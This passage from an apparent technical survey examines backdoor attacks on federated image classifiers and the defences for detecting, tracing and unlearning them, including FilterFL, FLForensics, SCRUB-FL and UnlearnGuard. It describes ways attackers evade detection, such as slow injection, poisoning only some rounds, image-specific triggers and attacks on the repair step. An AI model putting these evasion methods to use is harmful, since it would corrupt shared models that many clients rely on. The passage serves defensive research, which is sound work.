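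In one experiment with the same pattern, the five clients that FedMAST rejected most often had about the same mix of classes as the other clients, so unusual data may not explain the rejections. Main-task accuracy barely changed, from 95.74% before the attacks to 95.26% at the end. But that accuracy is an average over all test images, so it could hide a loss on something found only in those clients' data.

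Rejecting the whole round, as BaFFLe does, is simpler because the server doesn't have to identify the malicious clients, but a false alarm wastes every client's work in that round. Rejecting rounds also wastes much more work when attacks are frequent. With FilterFL's default settings, about 67% of rounds include at least one malicious client. A server that detected every attack and rejected those rounds would discard two-thirds of the training, while dropping only the malicious clients would discard about a tenth. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to stop the model from improving.

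The server can also keep the round but combine the client models in a way that limits the effect of extreme values, such as by taking the median of each parameter (the coordinate-wise median). If five clients return 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.80 for a parameter, the average is about 0.56 but the median is 0.51. After a false alarm, the honest clients still influence the result, although the median discards much of what only a few of them have learned.

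The median is a weak defence by itself. When Yang and colleagues used it in every round on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 61.30% of the time at α = 0.5 and 98.59% at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, accuracy was also almost ten points lower than in training without an attack. Using the median for a single round would reduce accuracy far less.

FedMAST combines these responses. In a reliable round, the server drops the client models it has flagged and averages the rest. If the round looks suspicious, for example because the updates split into two distinct groups or too few clients pass the tests, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted models instead. If fewer than three clients remain, it keeps the previous global model.

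After a suspicious round, the server also leaves that round's updates out of its record of normal behaviour. This is the same precaution as excluding a suspicious drop in loss when updating a moving threshold. A single false alarm leaves the record missing one entry, but a long series of them would leave the server comparing new models with an outdated history.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, FedMAST kept the average attack success rate between 0.9% and 2.6% against six attacks over the last 100 rounds. It added about 2.7 seconds to each round. These runs began with a record of 50 attack-free rounds. When the attack started in round 1, with no such record, the server accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the attack success rate reached about 20%. The server rejected all 98 later malicious updates.

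All the experiments used the median for suspicious rounds, so they do not show how much it contributed or whether another response would have worked better. The median seems most useful when the aggregated model is flagged but no client model stands out. The server then can't tell whether this is a false alarm or the attackers have spread the backdoor thinly across their updates. Taking the median keeps some of the round's training, but rejecting the round is safer if the evidence of a backdoor is strong.

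### When the server cannot see the client models

MASA, SURA, FedMAST and the third stage of FilterFL all need individual client models. Under secure aggregation, the server can still measure the aggregated model's loss drop, but after an alarm it can only reject the round or select other clients and try again.

Combining clients in small groups, as SAFELearning does, is a compromise. If the server could see each group's complete model, it could run the trigger images through it and exclude any group whose model responded strongly. A backdoor from one client would be less diluted in a group of three than in an average of ten, but excluding the group would also discard the updates of its two honest clients. The leading bits that SAFELearning reveals may not be enough to run a group's model accurately. Nobody appears to have tested FilterFL on group models.

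Clients can instead protect their data by adding random noise and leave their models visible. In this approach, called local differential privacy, a smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise. Yang and colleagues tested FilterFL with this approach on MNIST, with malicious clients adding no noise. At ε = 10, the attack success rate was 0.42%, compared with 99.89% without a defence. However, the noise reduced main-task accuracy from 98.55% to 85.56%, and to 51.23% at ε = 5.

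Homomorphic encryption hides more than noise does. It lets a server add encrypted updates without decrypting them, so it may not be able to read even the aggregated model. Whoever holds the decryption key would then have to run any loss test.

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026) leave the aggregated model unchanged and look for triggers when someone uses it. They run a small clean dataset through the model to identify "dormant" neurons, which respond only weakly to ordinary inputs. For each class, they set a limit based on how active these neurons normally become. If a new input pushes them past the limit, the system rejects the prediction.

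This test examines the aggregated model's internal activity, not its loss, and needs no client updates. Mastour and colleagues report that it detected every poisoned image given to a model with a 99% attack success rate and 90% main-task accuracy. The test's practical value also depends on how many ordinary inputs it rejects, because most users will never submit a trigger. The backdoor stays in the model, so every device that runs a copy needs the detector.

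Zhu, Mao and colleagues, in *Fend for Yourself!*, give the task to the clients. They argue that defences that rely on a trusted server conflict with technologies that hide client data from it. In their method for graph data, each honest client downloads the global model and then cleans it using knowledge saved from earlier rounds. The server does not need to inspect any model, but a client's protection depends on whether its saved knowledge is clean.

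## Tracing and repairing a backdoor found late

A server may learn of a backdoor long after the attack, for example when a user reports that the classifier labels every photograph with a certain sticker as "bird". By then it is too late to filter client models before release. The poisoned update became part of one global model, honest clients continued training that model, and their updates went into the next one. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues call this backdoor inheritance in *Never Too Late*. Banning the attacker prevents further poisoned updates but leaves the backdoor in place, and honest training may take hundreds of rounds to weaken it.

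The server could return to a global model saved before the attack, but it has to know when the attack began. Suppose training has reached round 500 and the backdoor entered in round 450. Restoring the model from round 200 would discard about 250 rounds of clean training, while restoring the one from round 460 would keep the backdoor.

### FLForensics: which clients lowered the loss

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes FLForensics, a method that starts from one misclassified input $x$ that contains the trigger, and from the target class $y$. The global model's loss on this pair fell from high to low during training, and FLForensics divides that decrease among the clients.

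During training, the server saves the global model and the client updates from some of the rounds. The score of client $i$ is

$$s_i=-\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}g_t^{(i)},$$

where the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. Here $w_t$ is the global model, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's change to it, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each term estimates how far the loss would have fallen if the server had used only that client's update. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues first scaled all updates to the same length, so the score depends on an update's direction and not its size.

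An honest client with many bird photographs also makes the model readier to answer "bird", so it can score as highly as an attacker. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way, using an image of random pixels labelled "bird". The honest client's updates tend to lower the loss on this image too, whereas the attacker's mainly affect images with the trigger. With invented numbers, the average scores might be:

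| Clients | Score on the triggered image | Score on the random image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Honest, many birds | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Honest, few birds | −0.02 | −0.01 | Not used |

The server then separates the clients as follows:

1. Rescale both scores to a comparable range and group the clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups without being told how many to expect.
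2. Keep only the groups whose average score on the triggered image is positive. This removes the honest clients with few birds.
3. Divide the total of the second scores by the total of the first scores over all the remaining groups. If the two groups in the example are the same size, the result is 0.51 / 1.10 = 0.46.
4. Flag every group whose own ratio is no higher than this. The malicious group, at 0.10, falls below the threshold, and the honest group does not. Clients outside any group face the same test individually.

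On CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious clients among 100, FLForensics classified every client correctly under two attacks that used triggers. Under a third attack, which used unusual natural images, it missed two of the 20 malicious clients. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged nine or ten honest clients under each attack, probably those with the most images of the target class.

The combined ratio used as the threshold is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always lies at or below it. As a result, if any group passes step 2, the method flags at least one client as malicious, even when the input is unrelated to any attack. This apparently happened when Jia and colleagues used a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels, which the model failed to learn. FLForensics flagged ten honest clients and none of the malicious ones.

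They therefore suggest checking the input first. If every remaining group has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, the triggered image and the random image behave alike, and the server should treat the misclassification as an ordinary mistake. This check correctly identified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes.

Attackers can also hide by poisoning only some rounds. When each malicious client attacked with a probability of 0.5 per round, FLForensics missed 10% of them, and the attack success rate was 54.5%. At a probability of 0.2, it missed 35%, but the attack success rate was only 20%. The server saved every tenth round in these tests. An attacker who knew this schedule might avoid detection by training honestly in the saved rounds, so it would be better to choose them at random.

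### Never Too Late: which rounds changed the answer

Zeng and colleagues first look for the attack rounds, then for the clients responsible. They designed the method for attackers who alternate between honest and poisoned training, a pattern that existing defences missed in their tests. For instance, clients' losses on their own data looked normal in every attack round.

The server again needs one triggered input that the final model has misclassified, and it must have kept the global model from every round. It proceeds in three steps:

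1. Run the input through all the saved global models and compare each output with the final model's output, using three measures of similarity. Calculate how much each measure changed from one round to the next. Three outlier detectors examine these changes, and a majority vote decides which rounds to flag.
2. Count how often each client took part in the flagged rounds, and treat those who appear repeatedly as attackers.
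3. Subtract these clients' updates in the flagged rounds from the final model, then rescale the result.

The first step is to score successive global models on a fixed input, much like calculating a loss drop in retrospect. This step relies on sudden changes in the score because a high similarity shows only that a model has the backdoor, which it may have inherited from an earlier one.

Zeng and colleagues summarise the method's accuracy as about 80% for rounds and 50% for attackers. The 80% is precision, meaning that about four in five flagged rounds were real attacks, but the method also missed many attack rounds. When three attackers used the whole trigger in three rounds, it found 58% of the attack rounds on MNIST and 63% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. With 12 attack rounds, it found 48% on MNIST and 35% on Fashion-MNIST. Later attacks are harder to find because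 the model already responds to the trigger, so its output barely changes.

Counting appearances can also implicate honest clients. Zeng and colleagues estimate that an attacker is more than five times as likely as an honest client to take part in any one attack round, and so more than 25 times as likely to appear in two given attack rounds. But with only three attackers among 100 clients, a factor of 25 raises the odds of guilt from 3:97 to 75:97, so a client seen in both rounds is still slightly more likely to be honest. Further appearances strengthen the case against a client. On MNIST, the method found 83% of the attackers when there were three, and 69% of the clients it flagged were attackers. With ten attackers, these figures fell to 48% and 53%.

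### Could a synthetic trigger start the search?

Both methods begin with a real triggered input, so somebody has to notice the misclassification and report the input. A server that generates its own candidate triggers might start sooner. FLForensics already uses one artificial input, a random image for comparison, and replacing it with a real image of the target class changed the verdict on at most two clients in 100. However, neither group tested a generated trigger.

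A generated trigger only has to produce the same response as the attacker's pattern in the model it was generated from. Earlier global models might respond to the two patterns quite differently. An update that taught the model the real trigger in round 200 might have had little effect on the loss of an image generated from the round 500 model. The client that sent the update would then get a low score.

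Using a FilterFL image to date the attack can also be circular. FilterFL optimises its images to contrast two models from one round, so the model's output on the image will change abruptly in that round whether or not anyone attacked. The change therefore cannot confirm the alarm. The image could still help find other rounds in which the response grew stronger.

If the server's operator finds a backdoor late, they may not know which earlier model to compare with the current one. A very old model is probably clean, but the generator would also pick up everything the global model has learned from honest clients since then. Trigger inversion avoids the comparison but needs suitable images.

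A generator also returns a candidate trigger for every class, whether or not the class has a backdoor, and FLForensics tends to flag some client as malicious whatever the input. The server would at least have to apply the check for ordinary mistakes, but the 96% and 98% figures for that check come from real inputs. Until someone tests FLForensics with generated triggers, they seem good enough for deciding which saved models to inspect, but not for banning a client.

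### Restoring a checkpoint

If the server has a triggered input, it can run that input through older and older checkpoints (saved global models) until one no longer produces the backdoor response. It can then restore that checkpoint and continue training without the suspected clients.

A weak response is easy to overlook. In one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the attackers acted in rounds 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56. A server that noticed only the change in round 44 would restore the model from just before that round, which already contained the effect of round 40. The loss helps detect a weak response because it falls even when the predicted label doesn't change.

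The safest checkpoint is the untrained model, which means retraining from scratch. Jia and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 after the attack with unusual natural images, leaving out the clients that FLForensics had flagged. Retraining lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%. Two malicious clients had escaped detection and presumably took part in the retraining.

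Adding the honest clients' stored updates to the old model avoids retraining, but it can make the rebuilt model inaccurate because each update was a correction to a particular global model and does not fit a different one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut on MNIST in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*. It removed the backdoor, but the rebuilt model misclassified 85% to 89% of ordinary images, compared with 5% to 6% after retraining.

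### Subtracting updates and distilling

Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, work backwards from the final model instead. Once the server knows who the attacker is, it subtracts everything that client contributed:

$$w'=w_T-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_i^t,$$

where $w_T$ is the final model, $K$ is the number of clients and $\Delta_i^t$ is the attacker's update in round $t$. If the attacker's changes to one parameter add up to 1.20 over the whole of training and there are ten clients, the server subtracts 0.12. It needs to store only a running total for each client, not every update.

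Subtracting the attacker's updates badly damages the model, because later honest updates were corrections to models that included them. The server repairs the damage with knowledge distillation. It runs unlabelled images through the backdoored model and trains the damaged model to give the same class probabilities. The backdoored model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so distillation should transfer its normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

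Wu and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of them malicious from the first round:

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 84.1% | 96.2% | 99.7% | 96.0% |
| After subtraction | 32.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| After subtraction and distillation | 84.8% | 2.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Distillation into an untrained model | 78.6% | 1.7% | 98.3% | 7.5% |
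| Retraining without the attacker | 84.3% | 3.8% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Further training by honest clients only | 84.2% | 94.3% | 99.7% | 86.5% |

They argue that subtraction guarantees complete removal of the backdoor, but the zeros in the second row are weak evidence, since a model that misclassifies most images will also fail to respond to the trigger. The results after distillation are more convincing. Distillation into an untrained model also removed most of the backdoor, which suggests that much of the cleaning comes from distilling on trigger-free images. Subtraction mainly seems to provide a better starting point, which adds about six points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

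On MNIST, the repaired model stayed free of the backdoor as long as fewer than 10% of the distillation images contained the trigger. But Wu and colleagues took these images from the same datasets as the clients' data, and a real server may not have such similar images.

This repair also depends on correct tracing. In another test on MNIST, four attackers each planted a quarter of a trigger. Removing one attacker left the complete trigger working, even after distillation, and the server had to remove at least two. Zeng and colleagues, who traced the attackers themselves, also found divided triggers harder to remove. On MNIST, their repair reduced attack success from 97.57% to 5.57% when every attacker used the whole trigger, but only from 98.42% to 17.98% when the attackers divided it. Accuracy fell by 1.6 and 3.5 points, respectively. These losses were much smaller than in Wu and colleagues'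 experiments, probably because Zeng and colleagues subtracted updates from only a few rounds.

### SCRUB-FL: unlearning without tracing

A server can also repair the final model without identifying any attacker. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, do this with synthetic inputs that the clients help to make. The procedure begins during training:

1. After ordinary training, each client looks for suspicious images in its own data. One technique flags images whose internal features lie unusually far along the main direction of variation within their class. Another splits each class into two groups according to the network's internal activity and flags the smaller group.
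2. The client trains a small generative adversarial network on the flagged images and sends the generator to the server with its client model.
3. The server averages the generators, just as it averages the client models, but does not use the result until training ends.
4. It then generates 1,000 images and trains the final global model to give every class the same probability on them. At the same time, it trains the model to keep classifying 500 clean, labelled images correctly.

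The training objective in the last step is

$$L=3\,\mathrm{mean}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k(x_g)\Big]+\mathrm{mean}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big],$$

where $x_g$ is a generated image and $x$ is a clean image of class $y$. With ten classes, the first bracket is 6.22 if the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.991 and every other class 0.001. It falls to its minimum of 2.30 when all ten probabilities are equal. If the generated images contain the trigger, the model thus learns that the trigger is no evidence for any class.

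Wehbi and colleagues tested SCRUB-FL with 100 clients, 20 of them in each round, and α = 0.5. These are averages over three types of trigger attack and over malicious shares of 20%, 30% and 40%:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 98.39% | 96.18% | 99.08% |
| Neural Cleanse | 66.98% | 12.70% | 37.26% | 8.62% |
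| SCRUB-FL | 77.88% | 4.04% | 91.23% | 3.88% |

Neural Cleanse reduced accuracy much more than SCRUB-FL did. It also needs clean, labelled images, but it uses no information collected during training. It is less clear how much the generated images contributed to SCRUB-FL's advantage. Every class has a smaller group, so honest clients also flag images, and their generators made up most of the average. The final images may therefore have shown many ordinary objects, which could help explain the loss of four or five points of accuracy. Wehbi and colleagues removed each detection technique in turn, and attack success stayed below 10% each time. They did not replace the generated images with noise or train on the clean images alone, so the clean images may account for part of the effect.

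The threat model is also lenient, because malicious clients may poison their data but must follow the rest of the procedure, including generator training. An attacker who can alter a client's model, as in model replacement, could presumably also send a useless generator.

### Attacks on the repair itself

Some repair methods ask the remaining clients for new updates while the server rebuilds the model. Wang and colleagues designed an attack, BadUnlearn, in which malicious clients still among them send updates that steer the rebuilt model back towards the poisoned one. They report that this defeats existing methods, so a server could complete the repair and still release a backdoored model.

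Their defence, UnlearnGuard, requests fewer new updates from clients. The server keeps all the global models and client updates from the original training. As it rebuilds the model, it estimates each remaining client's update by correcting the client's stored update for the difference between the old global model and the rebuilt one. It accepts an estimate that is no further from the client's recent stored updates than those updates are from one another. Otherwise, it requests a new update from the client.

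A second version compares the directions of the updates, because an attacker could pass a distance test with small changes. However, no update can fail this check as published. Its limit is the greatest similarity between any two stored updates, and the formula lets the server compare an update with itself, which always gives the maximum possible similarity.

Wang and colleagues report that UnlearnGuard withstands BadUnlearn, but they tested it only on MNIST. They also prove that the rebuilt model stays close to one retrained from scratch. The proof assumes that the server has found every malicious client from the original training and that the loss is shaped like a bowl, which a neural network's loss generally is not. Malicious clients also keep some influence, because the server still collects new updates in the first few rounds and whenever an estimate fails the check.

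### Storage, cooperation and what remains of the backdoor

The results below come from different attacks and datasets, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Repair | What the server keeps | What clients do | Accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLForensics, then retraining (CIFAR-10) | Global models and client updates from 150 rounds | Train again from the start | 81.9%, 82.8% | 17.4%, 5.6% |
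| Tracing by rounds, then subtraction (Fashion-MNIST, whole trigger) | All global models and client updates | Nothing | 87.49%, 82.17% | 99.50%, 8.03% |
| Subtraction and distillation (CIFAR-10) | One total per client and unlabelled images | Nothing | 84.1%, 84.8% | 96.2%, 2.2% |
| SCRUB-FL (CIFAR-10) | One generator and 500 labelled images | Train generators in every round | 81.67%, 77.88% | 98.39%, 4.04% |

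Subtraction with distillation has the best results, but Wu and colleagues told the server who the attacker was. UnlearnGuard also needs to know the attackers, stores at least as much data as tracing by rounds does, and requires some cooperation from clients during the repair.

FLForensics needed 15.22 GB of storage for CIFAR-10 with a small network, or about 1 MB for each saved model or update. A network with 100 times as many parameters would need about 1.5 TB. The server can reduce this by storing data from fewer rounds. With ten rounds instead of 150, FLForensics still classified 97% of clients correctly. Storing one running total for each of the 100 clients would take about 0.1 GB, but the server could not use it to distinguish the rounds in which a client attacked from those in which it was honest.

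Stored updates are also a privacy risk because, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, someone who breaks into the server after training could read them. Secure aggregation would prevent this but also rule out FLForensics and the subtraction of individual updates. The server could still find suspicious rounds, because that step uses only global models. If it keeps a list of participants, it could also count who took part in those rounds, then restore a checkpoint and exclude those clients. SCRUB-FL might work under secure aggregation too, since it needs only the averages of the client models and generators.

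## When the loss test fails

The loss test will miss some of the backdoors that a server has to repair. Some misses can come from a poor threshold or from mistaking a backdoor for honest learning. Others come from the method's assumptions about the global model, the attacker and the source of the test images, and adjusting the threshold won't fix those.

### A backdoor already in the global model

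Yang and colleagues assume that the previous global model is clean because the defence worked in every earlier round. If the defence missed a backdoor, that backdoor produces no contrast for the generator to find in later rounds, as in round 104 of the invented example above. Without a trigger image, the server cannot recognise the client models that maintain the backdoor. A second backdoor with a different trigger would still produce a contrast.

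If training starts from random parameters, the first global model is clean, and the assumption holds until the defence first misses an attack. On CIFAR-10, malicious clients took part in about 1,340 of the 2,000 rounds, so the defence had many chances to miss an attack. The attack success rate still ended close to that of an unattacked model, so either misses were rare or their effects faded. Yang and colleagues did not report how many poisoned client models entered the average, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

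The defence deteriorated quickly at looser thresholds. At α = 0.5, the attack success rate was 2.48% with a threshold of ρ = 0.5, 15.87% with ρ = 0.6 and 62.34% with ρ = 0.7. Poisoned models missed in early rounds may explain part of this rise by spoiling later comparisons, but a looser threshold also lets more poisoned models through in every round.

The assumption is weakest when the server starts from a model that someone else trained, or turns on the defence partway through training. The server could run trigger inversion on the starting model, which would require suitable images only once. It could instead compare the aggregated model with an older checkpoint that it has good reason to trust.

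### Backdoors that enter slowly

An attacker can also avoid a sudden change by lowering the loss gradually. A loss drop of 2.29 spread evenly over 20 rounds is about 0.11 per round, far below the drops of 1.05 to 1.20 in the honest rounds of the invented example above. After ten such rounds, the global model would give "bird" a probability of about 0.31 on the triggered image. The image would no longer be fully ambiguous, so the generator would be less likely to produce it.

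Slow injection mainly weakens tests of the aggregated model, because a backdoor diluted by averaging may still be obvious in a client model. But if averaging prevents the generator from recovering the trigger, FilterFL has no useful inputs for testing the client models. The attackers in FilterFL's experiments poisoned half of their training data, so their models probably responded strongly to the trigger. An attacker who kept each client model's response weak would be a harder test.

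*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes a related problem called backdoor leakage, which arises when users' data keep changing and training therefore continues indefinitely. A defence may remove most of the poisoned data in each iteration, so the attack success rate grows more slowly than main-task accuracy, but what it misses can accumulate. Good results over 2,000 rounds therefore do not guarantee protection for a model that is trained indefinitely.

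One remedy is to compare the aggregated model with an older checkpoint. With a checkpoint that is 20 rounds old, the full drop of 2.29 is visible again, but so is the effect of 20 rounds of honest learning, so the server needs a separate threshold. Comparing each aggregated model with checkpoints that are 1, 5 and 20 rounds old would cover several speeds of attack, but would roughly triple the time spent generating images.

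Another remedy is to add up small excesses over many rounds. The CUSUM method, which engineers use to find gradual faults in industrial processes, keeps a running total:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+d_t-k\big).$$

Here $d_t$ is the largest loss drop in round $t$, and $k$ is slightly above the usual drop in an honest round. Suppose honest drops average 1.10, $k$ is 1.15, and an attack raises every drop by 0.11. Each round then adds about 0.06 to the total, which passes 1.0 after 17 rounds. In honest rounds the total tends to fall back to zero.

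The example assumes that the attack raises the measured drop, but it may not. The generator searches for the strongest contrast. If honest learning already produces a drop of 1.10, the generator is unlikely to produce a trigger with a drop of 0.11. The score would then be the same with or without the attack, and there would be no excess to add up.

A fixed image that contains the trigger would avoid this problem. The drops in its loss over successive rounds add up to its first loss minus its last, so summing them is equivalent to comparing the current model with an older checkpoint. But the server would already need to know the trigger. Generating new images against an older checkpoint therefore seems more promising than adding up the loss drops of different images. Yang and colleagues tested neither remedy in their 2023 experiments, since they always used the global model from the previous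 round.

### Triggers that the generator may not find

FilterFL's second stage suits a trigger that is the same in every image. Dividing the trigger among clients did not defeat this stage on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, probably because the complete trigger was still one fixed pattern that the aggregated model could learn. In principle, a faint pattern covering the whole image should not defeat it either, because the generator can change every pixel.

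A trigger that varies from image to image, as warping does, is a more serious problem. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that trigger inversion and similar methods easily detect universal triggers, and propose FTA, an attack that trains a generator to alter images almost invisibly. FTA also makes the poisoned images produce internal features similar to those of the target class. With such a backdoor, there may be no single pattern that makes the model classify all other images as "bird". FilterFL averages a candidate pattern's effect over many images, so one that works on only a few would score poorly.

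A server could respond by training a generator that takes an image as input and returns a change designed for that image. This generator would have more freedom, and could even paint an ordinary bird over each truck. The comparison with the previous global model should discourage that, because the previous model would recognise the bird too. FilterFL's 2023 tests included no trigger that changed with the image, so they do not show how often the existing generator would fail on such triggers.

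The trigger might be whole images from outside the model's task rather than a pattern. Xu, Zhang and Hu described this kind of attack, called an out-of-distribution backdoor, in 2025. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles might label every handwritten digit as "bird". Their attack also keeps malicious client models close to honest ones in size and direction. They report that it evaded leading defences while main-task accuracy stayed high.

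FilterFL's first stage could find such a trigger, because the images it generates do not have to resemble the clients' data. The second stage might then miss it, because a backdoored model that classifies a digit as a bird may not do the same for a truck with the digit laid over it. A text-to-image model would help only if the operator happened to request pictures of digits.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, BNGuard, checks the running averages that batch normalisation keeps in each client model, because training on unfamiliar images shifts them. The server excludes client models whose averages look abnormal. The server does not have to guess the trigger, but the method works only if the network uses batch normalisation and the server can access the client models. Honest clients with unusual data could also shift their averages, so the server would have to choose the threshold for exclusion carefully.

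### Attackers who know about the defence

Most tests use attackers who do not adapt to the defence. Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL against an attacker who did adapt and who knew every client's model and the server's aggregation rule. They made 30% of the clients malicious and scored the client models. The table shows the results for SafeFL's clustering rule, again with the published error labels swapped.

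| Dataset | Detection accuracy | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed | Best of seven other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 6% | 3% | 85% |
| MNIST | 97% | 4% | 0% | 95% |
| FEMNIST | 94% | 9% | 0% | 83% |
| STL-10 | 96% | 4% | 3% | 82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95% | 7% | 0% | 81% |

In each round on CIFAR-10, the clustering rule missed about one of the 30 malicious clients and flagged about four of the 70 honest ones. The reported accuracy for the median rule, 89%, is again higher than that rule can achieve.

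This test used an attack that lowered the model's accuracy in general, not a backdoor, so there was no trigger, target class or attack success rate. Such an attack has to change the model's ordinary behaviour, and SafeFL's synthetic data may reveal that change, whereas a backdoor attacker wants ordinary behaviour to stay the same.

Dou and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the synthetic dataset. This assumption could matter a great deal, because SURA, which also tests client models on a small fixed set of images, failed almost completely when the attacker knew the images. SafeFL builds its dataset from global models that malicious clients have also received, so they might be able to make similar data, though they could not reproduce the server's random choices. The server could replace the dataset from time to time, but each replacement would require another long optimisation.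 FilterFL is less exposed because it generates its images after the clients have submitted their models.

Other defences have done badly against better-informed attackers. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker the aggregation rule, its settings and all the honest updates before the malicious clients submitted theirs. The paper's attacks, designed for 13 existing defences, broke all of them with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and some with only one.

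One explanation is that the failures depend on the distance, δ, between the average malicious update and the average honest one. This δ is unrelated to the δ that SD-CSFL uses for its false-positive budget. Outlier detection and robust averaging work well when the distance is large. Methods that clean the aggregated model, for example by training it further on clean data, work well when the distance is small, because the backdoor is then easy to remove.

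Suppose a detector stops every attack with a distance above 5, and further training removes every backdoor with a distance below 3. An attacker who knows both limits can aim for a distance of 4. If the server improved the further training so that it removed backdoors up to a distance of 6, the two methods together would cover every distance. With only one of them, the attacker can always choose a distance that the method handles badly.

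Fenaux and colleagues paired each of three detectors, Krum, Multi-Metrics and FLAME, with brief further training on clean images. FLAME groups similar client models, then limits their size and adds noise. None of their attacks defeated these combinations, even when the attacker had full information. But the server needed clean images from the same distribution as the clients' data. The standard set had 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data, which many federated servers would not have. The experiments also allowed at most eight malicious clients out of 20, whereas FilterFL worked on MNIST with a malicious majority.

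The same reasoning suggests that further training on clean data could strengthen the loss test. FilterFL catches client models that respond strongly to a generated trigger, and the extra training might remove the weak backdoors it misses. But the backdoors FilterFL misses may not be the ones this training removes, because a weak response to a generated image is not the same as a small distance between updates. The server would also need real data, so FilterFL would lose its main advantage.

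In the *BackFed* benchmark, Dao and colleagues tested published attacks and defences under the same conditions, using three datasets and three network designs. Popular attacks and defences both did worse than earlier papers had claimed. Several defences greatly reduced accuracy or slowed aggregation, and malicious clients often took so long to train that a server could exclude them with a deadline.

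A deadline for submitting updates could help against some of the attackers in FilterFL's experiments. On CIFAR-10, malicious clients made three times as many passes over their data as honest ones, so they would need about three times as long with similar hardware and datasets of the same size. An attacker with a faster computer could still meet the deadline, and a strict deadline would exclude honest clients with old phones.

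Neither paper's summary of results mentions a defence that tests models on synthetic inputs. The closest is MASA, which can use generated images and is one of the 13 defences that Fenaux and colleagues attacked. Their results give reason to doubt claims tested only against unprepared attackers, but they do not measure how FilterFL or SafeFL would perform.

### A compromised image generator

A server that uses a pretrained image generator has to trust whoever built it. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, consider systems that use a foundation model (a large pretrained model) to produce synthetic data for federated learning. An attacker exploits a weakness in the foundation model so that the synthetic data contain a backdoor. The server uses these data when it combines the client models, which transfers the backdoor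 to the global model and then to every client. According to Bi and Li, existing defences fail against this attack because it works differently from one that starts with a malicious client.

If a server uses synthetic images only to score models, the images can distort the test but cannot plant a backdoor through training. Suppose a compromised generator adds the attacker's trigger to all its pictures of birds. A client model with a backdoor for "bird" would classify these pictures confidently and have an unusually low loss. A rule that treats high loss as the warning sign would then favour the poisoned model over honest ones.

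FilterFL avoids this risk because its generators start from random parameters in every round. SD-CSFL is still exposed to it because it uses Stable Diffusion. Its operator can inspect the generated images, but faint triggers are hard to see. Using several image generators from unrelated developers would make it harder for one compromised generator to determine the outcome.

Bi and Li propose limiting a model's activations, the strength of the signals its neurons pass on, to stop backdoors from both malicious clients and compromised synthetic data. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually between 0 and 4, but the trigger raises it to 30. If the server caps the neuron at 5, ordinary images pass through unchanged, while the trigger loses most of its effect. The cap changes how the global model behaves without requiring the server to identify the source of the backdoor.

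However, if the server sets the limits using images that already contain the trigger, it may treat an activation of 30 as normal. A backdoor can also work through activations that each look normal. FTA seems likely to produce such a backdoor, since its training gives poisoned images internal features like those of genuine images from the target class.

### Computing cost and data other than images

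Generating new images every round can take a lot of computation. Ye and colleagues consider reverse-engineering defences impractical for federated learning, because detection has to run before every aggregation and across very many clients. FilterFL reduces the computation by generating images from the aggregated model, so the number of clients affects only the quick checks at the end.

Even so, it is slower than most alternatives. On CIFAR-100, it added 3.9 seconds per round, compared with 1.1 seconds for FLAME and less than 0.1 seconds for the coordinate-wise median. Over 2,000 rounds, that adds a little more than two hours on the single workstation that Yang and colleagues used. This delay would be acceptable in many systems, especially if the server spends longer waiting for phones to respond.

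The computation required could grow quickly with larger images and more classes. Photograph classifiers commonly use 224 × 224 images, which have 49 times as many pixels as the 32 × 32 images in CIFAR-100. With 1,000 classes, ten times as many as in the largest dataset in the 2023 experiments, one training step of the second stage would involve a million altered images. Testing each candidate on a random sample of 20 images would reduce this to 20,000, but a small sample might make it harder to distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature.

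SafeFL avoids most of this overhead because it generates its examples only once. Replacing them regularly to guard against an attacker who knows them would remove much of this advantage.

The experiments with FilterFL in 2023 and SafeFL in 2025 used seven datasets in total, all of images. The test would be much harder to carry out for next-word prediction on phones, federated learning's best-known use. A generator can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect on the loss, but it cannot make a word slightly more like another word. It could adjust the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but the result might not correspond to any real sentence. Adding a trigger to a sentence also changes its grammar and meaning in ways that adding a coloured square to a photograph does not.

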